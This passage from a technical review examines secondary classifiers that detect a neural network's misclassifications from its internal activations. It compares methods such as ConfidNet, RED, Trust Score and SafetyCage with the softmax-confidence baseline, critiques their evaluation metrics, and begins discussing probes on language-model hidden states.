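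Wu and colleagues' detector used the last convolutional layer, and adding other layers did not improve it. In the standard designs of their two networks, ResNet20 and InceptionV3, the average of each feature map in that layer is one penultimate activation. A map's conductance is then the change in that activation from the blank image to the input image, multiplied by the activation's weight for the predicted class. The detector therefore had much the same information as one trained on penultimate activations, but its inputs also depended on which class the network predicted.

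The researchers noticed that wrong predictions often lack the usual contributions from feature maps. InceptionV3 classified a photograph of an orange as a matchstick with a softmax probability of 0.991, almost as high as the 0.999 it gave a real matchstick. A few feature maps supplied most of the score for the real matchstick, while many maps each contributed a little for the orange. The table shows the average conductance of the most important feature map for each of four classes, in a layer somewhat before the last.

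| Predicted class | Average when the prediction is right | Average when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matchstick | 1.62 | 0.25 |
| Orange | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Stingray | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Bison | 1.89 | 0.65 |

Other maps are less consistent. The third most important map for "bison" had a higher average conductance when the prediction was wrong (0.64) than when it was right (0.55). A rule that checked only for strong contributions from a class's usual maps would miss such reversals. The researchers instead trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each to label each prediction right or wrong from the conductances of all the maps (2,048 for InceptionV3).

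The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 and on two random subsets of ImageNet, with 50 and 100 classes. AUROCs were reported only for the validation images. For the test images, the threshold was set so that the detector caught mistakes and approved correct predictions at about equal rates on the validation images. The last column can be calculated from the three before it and the size of the test set.

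| Data and primary network | Validation AUROC | Mistakes in the test set | Mistakes caught | Correct predictions wrongly flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.927 | 905 of 5,000 | 85.0% | 13.7% | 58% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 175 of 2,500 | 88.6% | 18.0% | 27% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, InceptionV3 | 0.941 | 556 of 5,000 | 89.6% | 15.3% | 42% |

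The ImageNet validation figures need some caution, partly because the 0.944 is based on only about 47 mistakes. The validation images also came from ImageNet's original training set. The researchers fine-tuned both networks for just two passes through the data, which suggests that the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. If so, they had seen the validation images before. The 50-class network was right on 98.1% of its validation images but only 93.0% of its test images, which is consistent with this. However, the 100-class detector did about equally well on both sets, so its test AUROC was probably close to 0.941.

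Another weakness is that the detector learned from the primary network's own training images. This worked partly because the networks still made many mistakes on those images. ResNet20, for example, was wrong on about 6,900 of its 50,000 training images (13.8%).

Wu and colleagues compared conductance with the label change rate, which is the share of slightly altered copies of a network that disagree with the original's prediction for an image. They made 100 copies of each network, changed a small random fraction of the weights in each, and kept only copies with at least 90% of the original accuracy. For the 100-class network, the label change rate averaged about 7% for correct predictions and 42% for wrong ones.

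The label change rate had lower validation AUROCs on all three datasets (0.887, 0.931 and 0.901). But on the 50-class test images it caught 94.3% of the mistakes, compared with 88.6% for conductance, and flagged almost the same share of correct predictions. It requires running 100 networks for each image, while conductance requires 11 runs of one network and some extra gradient calculations. The simplification for the last layer would reduce this to one run and a stored result for the blank image.

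Another small neural network combined the two scores and raised the validation AUROCs to 0.933, 0.957 and 0.946. The researchers tried the combined detector at three thresholds on the 5,000 test images with 100 classes. Some of these counts are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Threshold | Mistakes caught, of 556 | Correct predictions wrongly flagged, of 4,444 | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
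| Few false alarms | 310 | 120 | 72% |
| Middle | 495 | 630 | 44% |
| Few missed mistakes | about 553 | about 2,530 | 18% |

At the middle threshold, a person would have to check 1,125 of the 5,000 images. Correcting every mistake among them would raise accuracy from 88.9% to 98.8%. (The paper gives 98.4%, but the 61 remaining mistakes are 1.2% of the images.) At the strictest threshold, the person would check only 430 images, and accuracy would rise to 95.1%.

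### Pooled faults and balanced tests

Gorbett and Blanchard report AUROCs of 0.973 on CIFAR-10, 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images) and 0.941 on ImageNet. These figures pool ordinary misclassifications with corrupted images, adversarial examples and images from unknown classes. The table shows results for misclassifications alone.

| Primary network's data | Headline AUROC, all faults | All faults, ordinary network | Misclassifications only, ordinary network |
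|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.957 | 0.931 | 0.847 |
| ImageNet | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.898 |

The first two headline figures come from networks trained with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give roughly equal probabilities to all classes when an image is unrelated to any of them. These figures therefore don't show how well a check works when added to an ordinary trained network. The ImageNet figure for misclassifications is also uncertain, because two column headings in the paper appear to be swapped. If the headings are correct as printed, the AUROC is 0.868, but then the headline figure of 0.941 also appears in the wrong column.

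Ordinary mistakes were harder to detect than most other faults. On CIFAR-10, the linear support vector machine reached 0.989 for photographs of scenes, 1.0 for house numbers and 0.982 for corrupted images. A pooled AUROC can hide poor results on mistakes, because it is a weighted average over the kinds of fault:

pooled AUROC = sum over kinds of (share of all faults × AUROC for that kind)

When a single detector is compared against one set of correct predictions, its pooled AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of fault, weighted by how common each kind is. If ordinary mistakes make up 5% of the faults, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.85 on them and 0.98 on the other faults, the pooled AUROC is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.974. Raising the AUROC on ordinary mistakes from 0.85 to 0.90 would add only 0.0025 to the pooled figure. In Gorbett and Blanchard's CIFAR-10 data, most other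 kinds of fault had at least 3,500 examples, compared with 475 misclassifications, so ordinary mistakes may have made up less than 5% of the faults.

Pooling also means that a detector can score well by recognising noisy images instead of wrong predictions, if all the correct examples are clean and many of the faulty ones are noisy. Gorbett and Blanchard partly tested for this by comparing corrupted images that the network classified correctly with corrupted images it got wrong. The AUROC was 0.956, so the activations contained information about whether the prediction was correct as well as about the noise.

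Detectors were also tested on kinds of fault missing from their training data. One trained on adversarial examples, house numbers and corrupted images scored 0.863 on ordinary CIFAR-10 misclassifications, compared with 0.939 for one trained on misclassifications. The activations for unfamiliar faults and ordinary mistakes therefore have something in common, but training on known mistakes still helps. Leaving out adversarial examples had a larger effect, lowering the score on them from 0.999 to 0.822.

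The support vector machine looked especially strong when the primary network was very confident. Among CIFAR-10 images with a maximum softmax probability above 0.99999, it detected faults with an AUROC of 0.922, while the softmax probability itself was barely better than chance at 0.513. But this test again mixed several kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how well the method finds confident mistakes on ordinary images.

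Gorbett and Blanchard tested on equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions, which also makes the share of flagged predictions that are wrong look much higher than it would be in use. On ImageNet, the threshold that caught 95% of the misclassifications wrongly flagged 39.5% of the correct predictions.

| Test of the same detector | Mistakes flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Flag precision |
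|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 correct predictions | 950 | 395 | 71% |
| 1,000 mistakes and 19,000 correct predictions | 950 | 7,505 | 11% |

The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the proportion of mistakes in the test set. Gorbett and Blanchard's detector scored 0.911 on this measure for CIFAR-10 misclassifications, where guessing would score 0.5. Joung and colleagues' MNIST prober scored much lower despite a higher AUROC, largely because its test set kept the natural proportion of mistakes.

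Balancing also left few examples for CIFAR-10. With 475 mistakes and 475 correct predictions, each round of five-fold cross-validation trained on about 760 examples with 2,058 features each. The detector scored 0.939, with a standard error of about 0.008, which is nearly as large as its lead over the maximum softmax probability, which scored 0.930. On Tiny ImageNet, the maximum softmax probability did better, scoring 0.860 against the detector's 0.847.

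### Learning from correct predictions

A detector can also learn what correct predictions look like and flag anything that differs too much. Johnsen and Remonato, in *SafetyCage*, took this approach in 2024. They used pre-activation values, the units' weighted sums before ReLU. For each class, they recorded the average μ of these values over the correct predictions, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. A new case with values z then gets a score called the squared Mahalanobis distance from its predicted class:

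U = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With one unit, U is the squared number of standard deviations between its activation and the average for correct predictions. If that average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an activation of 3.5 is three standard deviations away, so U = 9. With many units, U also accounts for correlations between them. If two units normally rise together, a case where only one is high gets a large U even if neither activation is unusual alone.

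Johnsen and Remonato converted U into a p-value, the estimated chance that a correct prediction would be at least this far from the average, and flagged predictions with a p-value below a threshold. They tested the method on a small network that was 98% accurate on MNIST digits. The network made 196 mistakes on 10,000 test images. The best setting caught 117 of them (60%) but also flagged 526 correct predictions, so only 18% of the flagged predictions were wrong.

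The threshold for this result was a p-value of 2.32 × 10⁻¹¹. About one in 19 correct predictions fell below it, compared with the one in 43 billion expected if the pre-activation values followed the bell-shaped distribution that the calculation assumes. Johnsen and Remonato also tried a version without this assumption, which compares U with the distances observed for past correct predictions. With an ordinary threshold of 0.05, it caught 57% of the mistakes with a precision of 19%. This result matters because the researchers appear to have chosen the first threshold using the test images.

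A detector that used only the penultimate layer did as well as one that used any combination of layers. Joining the activations from all the layers into one long list gave worse results. The detector learned from the primary network's training images, though the paper suggests that new images might be better.

The method performed close to random guessing on a much worse network, which had the same design but classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The method relies on mistakes lying at the edge of a class's cluster of correct predictions, but this network's correct and wrong predictions overlapped completely in a two-dimensional plot of the penultimate layer.

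A later version of the method, *SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025), uses activations from wrong predictions as well as correct ones. For each class, it looks for the direction in which the two groups differ most. It performed about as well as two leading methods. In these tests, the output layer was the most useful for detecting mistakes, and information from earlier layers did not necessarily help.

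Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, applied this version to the penultimate layer of an MNIST network with 97% accuracy. They trained the detector on separate data and chose its threshold to maximise the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely flags match mistakes on a scale from −1 to 1. The detector scored 0.48 on 1,000 test images and flagged about 26 of them. With about 30 mistakes in total, these figures imply that roughly 14 flags were correct, so about half of the flags were right and the detector missed about half of the mistakes. The original SafetyCage scored 0.31, but on a different network, so the newer method may not account for the whole improvement.

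The same paper describes a way to investigate a flagged prediction. After the detector flagged a handwritten 9 that the network had classified as a 5, the researchers searched past images that the network had also wrongly classified as 5 for those with the most similar penultimate-layer activations. Seeing these images next to the new one can help a person understand the mistake.

Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, looked for unusual combinations of active units throughout a network. They first used the training images to calculate how often each unit m is active when unit n is active:

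rate(n, m) = number of inputs that activate both n and m / number of inputs that activate n

A rare co-activation occurs when two units with a low rate are both active for the same input. The researchers counted these pairs in four networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, each with one type of clothing left out of its training data. The table gives the counts for one network trained without ankle boots, with 5% as the limit for a rare pair.

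| Rare co-activations per image | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Ankle boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| Maximum | 739,477 | 688,498 | 494,998 |

The counts for ankle boots stand out clearly, but those for wrong predictions barely differ from those for correct ones. Although the difference was statistically significant in this network, the ranges overlap so much that the count would be a poor guide to whether a single prediction is wrong. In two of the four networks, the difference was not significant.

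One problem is that the count gives every rare pair the same weight, whereas a trained detector can learn which combinations tend to accompany mistakes. Another is that an unfamiliar image may not produce many more rare pairs than a familiar one. When the missing class was shirts, the average count was only 42,831, compared with 38,167 for correct predictions. The network had learned T-shirts, pullovers and coats, so shirts probably activated many familiar combinations. The same problem arises with ordinary mistakes when an image closely resembles the wrong class.

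Two studies from 2026 continue to treat failures as unusual cases. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) applies the idea to false negatives. It uses an object detector's internal representations to find images in which the detector missed a pedestrian or another safety-critical object. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* justifies its distance measure on the grounds that some of the variation in the penultimate activations barely affects the maximum softmax probability.

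### An unstable detector with weak baselines

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* reports an average AUROC of 0.790 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for most of the other methods tested. Its method treats the activations at each of five points in a ResNet-50 as a signal and calculates 112 numbers that describe the signal's frequencies, its patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A recurrent neural network then processes the five sets of numbers as a sequence, in both directions, and estimates the chance that the ResNet-50's prediction is wrong.

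The average includes one run in which the detector did no better than chance. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, a standard deviation of 0.253. The paper suggests training several detectors and combining them. Its later experiments use only the first run, and removing the frequency features raised that run's AUROC to 0.958. Because results vary so much between runs, we can't tell from single runs which features matter.

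The comparison methods did suspiciously badly. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.505, so the network's confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. Gorbett and Blanchard found 0.930 for the same measure, also with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and with similar accuracy (about 95%, against 94%). The paper attributes the low scores to correct and wrong predictions coming from the same kind of data, but this was also true in Gorbett and Blanchard's test. A version of the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.327, so reversing its ranking would have given 0.673, higher than any of the other comparison methods. These results suggest either an error in the evaluation or a very unusual network, so the detector's large lead is unreliable evidence.

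The detector was trained on correct and wrong predictions from the validation set, and its reported score comes from mistakes in the same set. The paper doesn't describe splitting the set between training and testing. If the same images were used for both, the detector could have scored well by memorizing them.

The evidence that spectral drift causes mistakes is also weak. The paper defines spectral drift as the difference in frequency content between one layer's activations and the next. Average drift was 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations by the paper's measure. If drift follows a bell curve in both groups, drift alone would have an AUROC of only about 0.55. On the smaller ResNet-18, the full method had an AUROC of 0.519, little better than guessing.

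### Results side by side

The figures in this table can't be used to rank the detectors, because the data, primary networks and test quality all differ. "Natural" means the test kept the network's actual proportion of mistakes, shown in brackets.

| Study | Data | Layer | Detector | Test balance | Misclassification AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Last convolutional (conductance) | Neural network, two hidden layers | Natural (17%) | 0.927, validation |
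| Wu and colleagues | ImageNet, 50 classes | Last convolutional (conductance) | Neural network, two hidden layers | Natural (2%) | 0.944, validation |
| Wu and colleagues | ImageNet, 100 classes | Last convolutional (conductance) | Neural network, two hidden layers | Natural (9%) | 0.941, validation |
| Gorbett and Blanchard | CIFAR-10 | Penultimate and softmax | Linear support vector machine | Equal numbers | 0.939 |
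| Gorbett and Blanchard | Tiny ImageNet | Penultimate and softmax | Linear support vector machine | Equal numbers | 0.847 |
| Gorbett and Blanchard | ImageNet | Penultimate and softmax | Linear support vector machine | Equal numbers | 0.898 (0.868 as printed) |
| Joung and colleagues | MNIST | Penultimate | Three-layer neural network | Natural (2%) | 0.984 |
| Johnsen and Remonato | MNIST | Penultimate, before ReLU | Mahalanobis distance | Natural (2%) | Not reported; caught 60%, wrongly flagged 5.4% |
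| Myllyaho and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | All hidden layers | Count of rare co-activations | Natural (4% to 12%) | Not reported; small or no difference |
| *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* | CIFAR-10 | Five points across the network | Recurrent neural network | Natural (about 6%) | 0.790 ± 0.253, validation |

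## Does the check beat the network's own confidence?

The check sometimes beats the network's own confidence, usually by a small margin. The maximum softmax probability is the baseline because the primary network already computes it, with no need for a second model or extra labels. A secondary classifier is worth building only if it finds more mistakes for the same number of flagged predictions. Gorbett and Blanchard's support vector machine, for example, did slightly better than the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet.

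### The baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that maximum softmax probability alone can help detect a network's errors. They trained networks on images and text and ranked the test predictions by this number.

| Task | Predictions that were wrong | AUROC | Average probability given to wrong predictions |
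|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Parts of speech in news articles | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The last column shows why the probability is misleading on its own. The digit network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.86. But its correct answers tended to score even higher, so ranking answers by probability was still useful. The film reviews are the only two-class task in the table and have the lowest AUROC.

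Hendrycks and Gimpel expected later methods to beat their baseline. They tested one alternative, which added a component that reconstructs the input, and it beat the baseline on some tasks but not all.

### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compared each prediction with nearby labelled examples. Their method first removes outliers from each class, meaning the examples that lie far from their tenth-nearest neighbour. It then computes

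trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the mammogram network predicts "calcification" for a patch. If the nearest example with a calcification is 3.0 away and the nearest example without one is 1.5 away, the trust score is 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5. A score below 1 is a warning sign because the patch is closer to a class the network did not choose. The distances can be measured between raw inputs or between activations from any layer.

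Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a low score means the network probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The network's prediction may still be right, since even the best classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous patches.

The score beat the network's own confidence on five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used to test learning methods. The advantage shrank as the network trained for longer and became more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, the score gave little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Results were similar whether they computed the score from the logits, the fully connected layer before them, or a version of that layer compressed to 20 dimensions.

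### ConfidNet

ConfidNet, a five-layer network by Corbière and colleagues, estimates the probability that the primary network gives to the correct class. It is the closest of these methods to the check because it also takes the penultimate activations as input. The table compares it with the maximum softmax probability on the same primary networks. In the precision-recall columns, wrong predictions are the positive class.

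| Data and primary network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Precision-recall area, softmax | Precision-recall area, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.1% | 97.8% | 37.7% | 57.4% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 98.6% | 98.8% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 93.2% | 93.4% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.5% | 92.1% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
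| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| Road scenes (CamVid), SegNet | 84.4% | 85.0% | 48.5% | 50.5% |

ConfidNet did better in every comparison, but its AUROC was never more than 0.7 percentage points higher. The gains in area under the precision-recall curve were much larger on MNIST, where mistakes are rare. When only 2% of predictions are wrong, moving a few correct ones out of the top of the list of suspected errors greatly increases the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, but barely changes the AUROC.

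These figures are for the version of ConfidNet that retrains its own copy of the earlier layers. With only the frozen network's activations, ConfidNet scored 72.7% on the precision-recall measure for CIFAR-100, so most of the small gain there came from retraining the copy. On MNIST with the small convolutional network, the frozen-activation version reached 43.9%, so most of the gain came from the existing activations.

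Corbière and colleagues also tested Trust Score. It beat softmax on the simplest MNIST network, with an AUROC of 97.5%, but did worse on all the other networks. On CIFAR-10 it scored 88.5%, three points below softmax.

### RED

RED (Residual-based Error Detection) starts from the maximum softmax probability and learns to correct it. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, describe the method, which works as follows:

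1. Give each labelled case a target of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.
2. Subtract the maximum softmax probability from the target. For a prediction with a probability of 0.73, this difference, called the residual, is 0.27 if the prediction was right and −0.73 if it was wrong.
3. Train a Gaussian process to predict the residual. A Gaussian process estimates a value for a new case from similar past cases, and also estimates how uncertain that value is.
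4. For a new case, add the predicted residual to the maximum softmax probability.

If most similar cases were wrong, the predicted residual might be −0.20, and the score for the new patch would fall from 0.73 to 0.53. Two cases count as similar if both their inputs and their softmax outputs are close. When a new case resembles none of the past ones, the predicted residual is near zero, so the score stays close to the original probability.

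Qiu and Miikkulainen tested RED on 125 UCI datasets, with ten random splits of each. Their main measure was average precision, which is similar to the area under the precision-recall curve. The paper reports a comparison with softmax for 122 datasets. RED was significantly better on 87, with no significant difference on the other 35. By AUROC, it was better on 61, worse on one and no different on 60.

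The other learned methods did badly in the same experiment, which ranked eight methods on each dataset by average precision, with 1 as the best rank. RED had an average rank of 1.4, and softmax came second at 2.9. Trust Score averaged 3.9 and ConfidNet 6.1. Introspection-Net, a neural network that learns from the primary network's logits whether a prediction is right, averaged 5.3.

The researchers also compared the methods on larger image classifiers, giving each method the logits as input features. The table shows average precision, with mistakes as the positive class.

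| Data and primary network | Softmax | Trust Score | ConfidNet | Introspection-Net | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 47.1% | 48.8% | 45.8% | 42.1% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 48.8% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 40.5% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 69.7% | 73.4% |

Trust Score did better here than in Corbière and colleagues' tests, possibly because distances are more meaningful among 10 or 100 logits than in a larger set of features. ConfidNet did worse than in those tests, scoring below softmax on both CIFAR-10 networks. It was designed for penultimate activations, and the logits may have lacked useful information that those activations contain. RED doesn't use penultimate activations, so its success is little evidence of how well they work.

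### When the primary network's accuracy counts

All these results compare how well each method ranks right and wrong predictions. A user also cares how many mistakes the network makes, and a risk-coverage curve shows both. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of cases that the system does not reject, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases, which is usually their error rate. In the earlier example, where a radiologist took over 100 of 1,000 patches, coverage was 90% and selective risk was 1.1%. Changing the threshold gives the other points on the curve.

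The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC and AUROC can favour different methods. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compare ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and averages the softmax outputs. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and Monte Carlo dropout had the lower AURC on both datasets.

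AURC is also flawed because it gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. If the most confident of 1,000 predictions is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the system keeps one prediction, at least 50% when it keeps two, and so on. That mistake adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as one ranked 500th, although it goes undetected at only twice as many thresholds.

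Traub and colleagues propose counting undetected mistakes as a share of all cases, including those sent to a person. Averaging this share over all levels of coverage gives a measure called AUGRC. For simple right/wrong errors, it depends only on the AUROC and the share of predictions that are wrong, m. To see why, pick two predictions at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. The first is an undetected mistake if it is wrong and at least as confident as the second. The second is also wrong with probability m, in which case the first is more confident half the time. Otherwise the second is right, and the first is more confident with probability 1 − AUROC. So

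AUGRC = m² / 2 + m(1 − m)(1 − AUROC)

Suppose one mammogram network is wrong on 4% of patches and its check has an AUROC of 0.90, while another is wrong on 3% and its check has an AUROC of 0.88. The first check is better at ranking mistakes above correct predictions, but the formula gives an average of 4.6 undetected mistakes per thousand patches for the first system and 3.9 for the second.

The secondary classifier leaves the primary network unchanged, so m is the same for every check on that network. The check with the best AUROC therefore always has the best AUGRC too. The choice between the two metrics matters when a rival method, such as dropout, changes the predictions.

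### Large comparisons

Jaeger and colleagues used six image datasets to compare confidence scores from several research fields, which had mostly been tested separately. The table shows the AURC (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, for three of the scores, using convolutional networks and ordinary test images.

| Data | Maximum softmax probability | ConfidNet | Softmax averaged over dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
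| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 62.3 | 143 | 52.6 |
| Groups of ImageNet classes (BREEDS) | 8.19 | 8.30 | 7.79 |
| Lymph-node tissue (CAMELYON) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 4.75 |

ConfidNet beat the ordinary softmax probability on three datasets and lost on three. It did much worse on the wild animals but halved the AURC on the tissue images. The tissue result is interesting because that task has two classes (tumour or no tumour), like the mammogram example. However, its results varied so much between training runs that the researchers averaged ten runs, and the AURC doesn't show how much of the gain came from better ranking.

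The two other learned confidence scores in the study also did not consistently beat softmax. A Mahalanobis distance, similar to the one in SafetyCage but computed on the features of a vision transformer (a newer type of image classifier), did worse than that network's softmax probability on all six ordinary test sets. The study also included corrupted images and other unfamiliar data, and Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested outperforms softmax across a realistic range of causes of failure.

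They also criticise how earlier papers tested their methods. Researchers usually compared a new score only with others from the same field, and on only a few kinds of data. Some used the AUROC to compare methods that change the classifier, so each method was tested on a different set of mistakes. A method that makes the classifier worse can look good on such a test if the extra mistakes are easy to detect.

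Rounding can also make the softmax baseline look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, when the larger of two logits exceeds the other by about 17 or more, the computed probability is exactly 1. All such predictions therefore get the same confidence score, even though their logits differ. The table shows the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability for the vision transformer at three levels of numerical precision.

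| Data | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| BREEDS | 72.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | 68.8% | 83.6% | 88.1% |

On CIFAR-10, computing the softmax in 64 bits instead of 32 added nine points, many times the gain over softmax reported in ConfidNet's own paper. A detector compared with a 32-bit baseline could therefore appear much better even if it added no information beyond the logits. The convolutional networks, which were less confident, lost almost nothing at 32 bits. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64 bits or dividing the logits by a temperature first.

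Their ranking of methods is less certain than their main conclusion because it relies on the AURC. Traub and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets and found that replacing the AURC with the AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them.

Later papers mostly repeat the 2022 conclusion, and the two statements described here are not new evidence. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) says the maximum softmax probability is still the best score across many datasets and networks, but cites research from 2023. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) says that elaborate alternatives rarely beat the maximum softmax probability, and cites a comparison on medical images in which no score was best in every setting.

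### MetaErr's impossible figures

*MetaErr* reports that a second network beat softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. That network takes the original image as input, so even sound results would not show that activations help. The primary networks were deliberately poor, with accuracies of 64%, 23% and 20%. The paper ranks the test images by confidence and gives the primary network's accuracy on the top 10%, 20% and so on. The second network beat softmax by at most 2.3 percentage points, and averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone.

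Some of these figures are impossible. The CIFAR-10 network was right on about 6,408 of 10,000 test images, so if the system keeps 7,000 predictions, at most 6,408 of them (91.5%) can be right. The paper reports 92.54% for the averaged score, which would require about 6,478 correct predictions.

The second network's own results are also suspicious. At every level of coverage on all three datasets, the accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the highest possible. To achieve this, the second network would have had to separate right from wrong predictions almost perfectly, and no other detector discussed here comes close to that. An evaluation error is a more likely explanation, so the results are not good evidence that a second network beats softmax.

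### Correcting confidence instead of replacing it

The most consistent gains come from methods that adjust the maximum softmax probability rather than replace it. RED adds a residual to it, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* combines it with a distance computed from the penultimate activations. The paper's method, CANARY, matched or beat softmax by AUROC in 379 of 385 tests. In the other six, its AUROC was lower by at most 0.0002. The tests covered five networks and images that differed in various ways from the training data.

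Combining the two scores doesn't always help. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also added a feature distance to softmax confidence, for a ten-class image classifier, and detection got worse. The distance contained some information about mistakes but ranked them less well than confidence did. This result comes from a single run.

In CANARY's experiments, measuring how unusual an image is for its predicted class, instead of for the whole training set, raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone. The gain fell to about 0.2 points when the distance was combined with softmax, which suggests that the softmax probability already contained most of the information the better distance added. For this reason, CANARY discards the directions in which the activations vary most, which tend to be the ones that separate the classes. It can also put almost all the weight on softmax if the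 distance doesn't help.

A secondary classifier that takes the softmax outputs as extra inputs must learn how much to rely on them from a limited number of the network's mistakes, and it can learn the wrong weights. Gorbett and Blanchard's detector had these inputs and still did worse than the network's own confidence on Tiny ImageNet. It would be safer to start from the softmax score and learn only a correction to it, with a penalty on large corrections.

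Even a reliable gain may be small. CANARY improved the AUROC by 0.42 percentage points on one vision transformer and by 0.08 points on another of the same design, where the softmax probability was already better at ranking mistakes. Across networks, the gain was smaller where softmax already ranked mistakes well, which makes sense because a well-fitted output layer leaves little for a second model to learn from the same activations.

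ConfidNet raised the AUROC from 91.5% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10. For a network that is wrong on 6% of cases, the AUGRC formula equates this gain to a drop in the average number of undetected mistakes from about 6.6 to 6.2 per thousand cases. Reducing the network's error rate from 6% to about 5.75% would have the same effect. If the primary network can still be changed, correcting one mistake in 24 may be easier than building and maintaining a check.

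None of these comparisons reports false positives and false negatives separately. For a two-class network, a fair test of the four-group check would compare each of its two detectors with the network's own probability within the same predicted class. Ranking all predictions together by maximum softmax probability would be a weaker baseline.

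## Does the same check work on language models?

A second classifier can predict many of a language model's mistakes on questions similar to those in the classifier's training data, with AUROCs mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. On other kinds of task, it often does little better than chance or the model's own token probabilities. It is also unclear whether the classifier detects errors in the answer or only the difficulty of the question, since a hard question makes a mistake likely before the model starts answering.

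### What changes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, much as an image classifier's output layer does for its classes. Researchers call one layer's activations at one token a hidden state, and they usually use the term "probe" for a secondary classifier that takes hidden states as input.

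In a language model, the penultimate layer is no longer the obvious one to train the second classifier on. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that the last hidden layer mainly serves to generate the next token, whereas a user wants to know about the whole answer. A model with 32 layers that writes a 20-token answer produces 640 hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers in the models they studied, so the user has to choose both a layer and a token. A second classifier can also add more here than in a two-class network, because the language model's output layer never learned to judge whether an answer is right.

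Someone also has to decide which answers are right. Researchers usually compare answers with an answer key, sometimes using another language model as the grader, and for computer code they can run tests. Answer keys are often incomplete. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a key that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" would be marked wrong.

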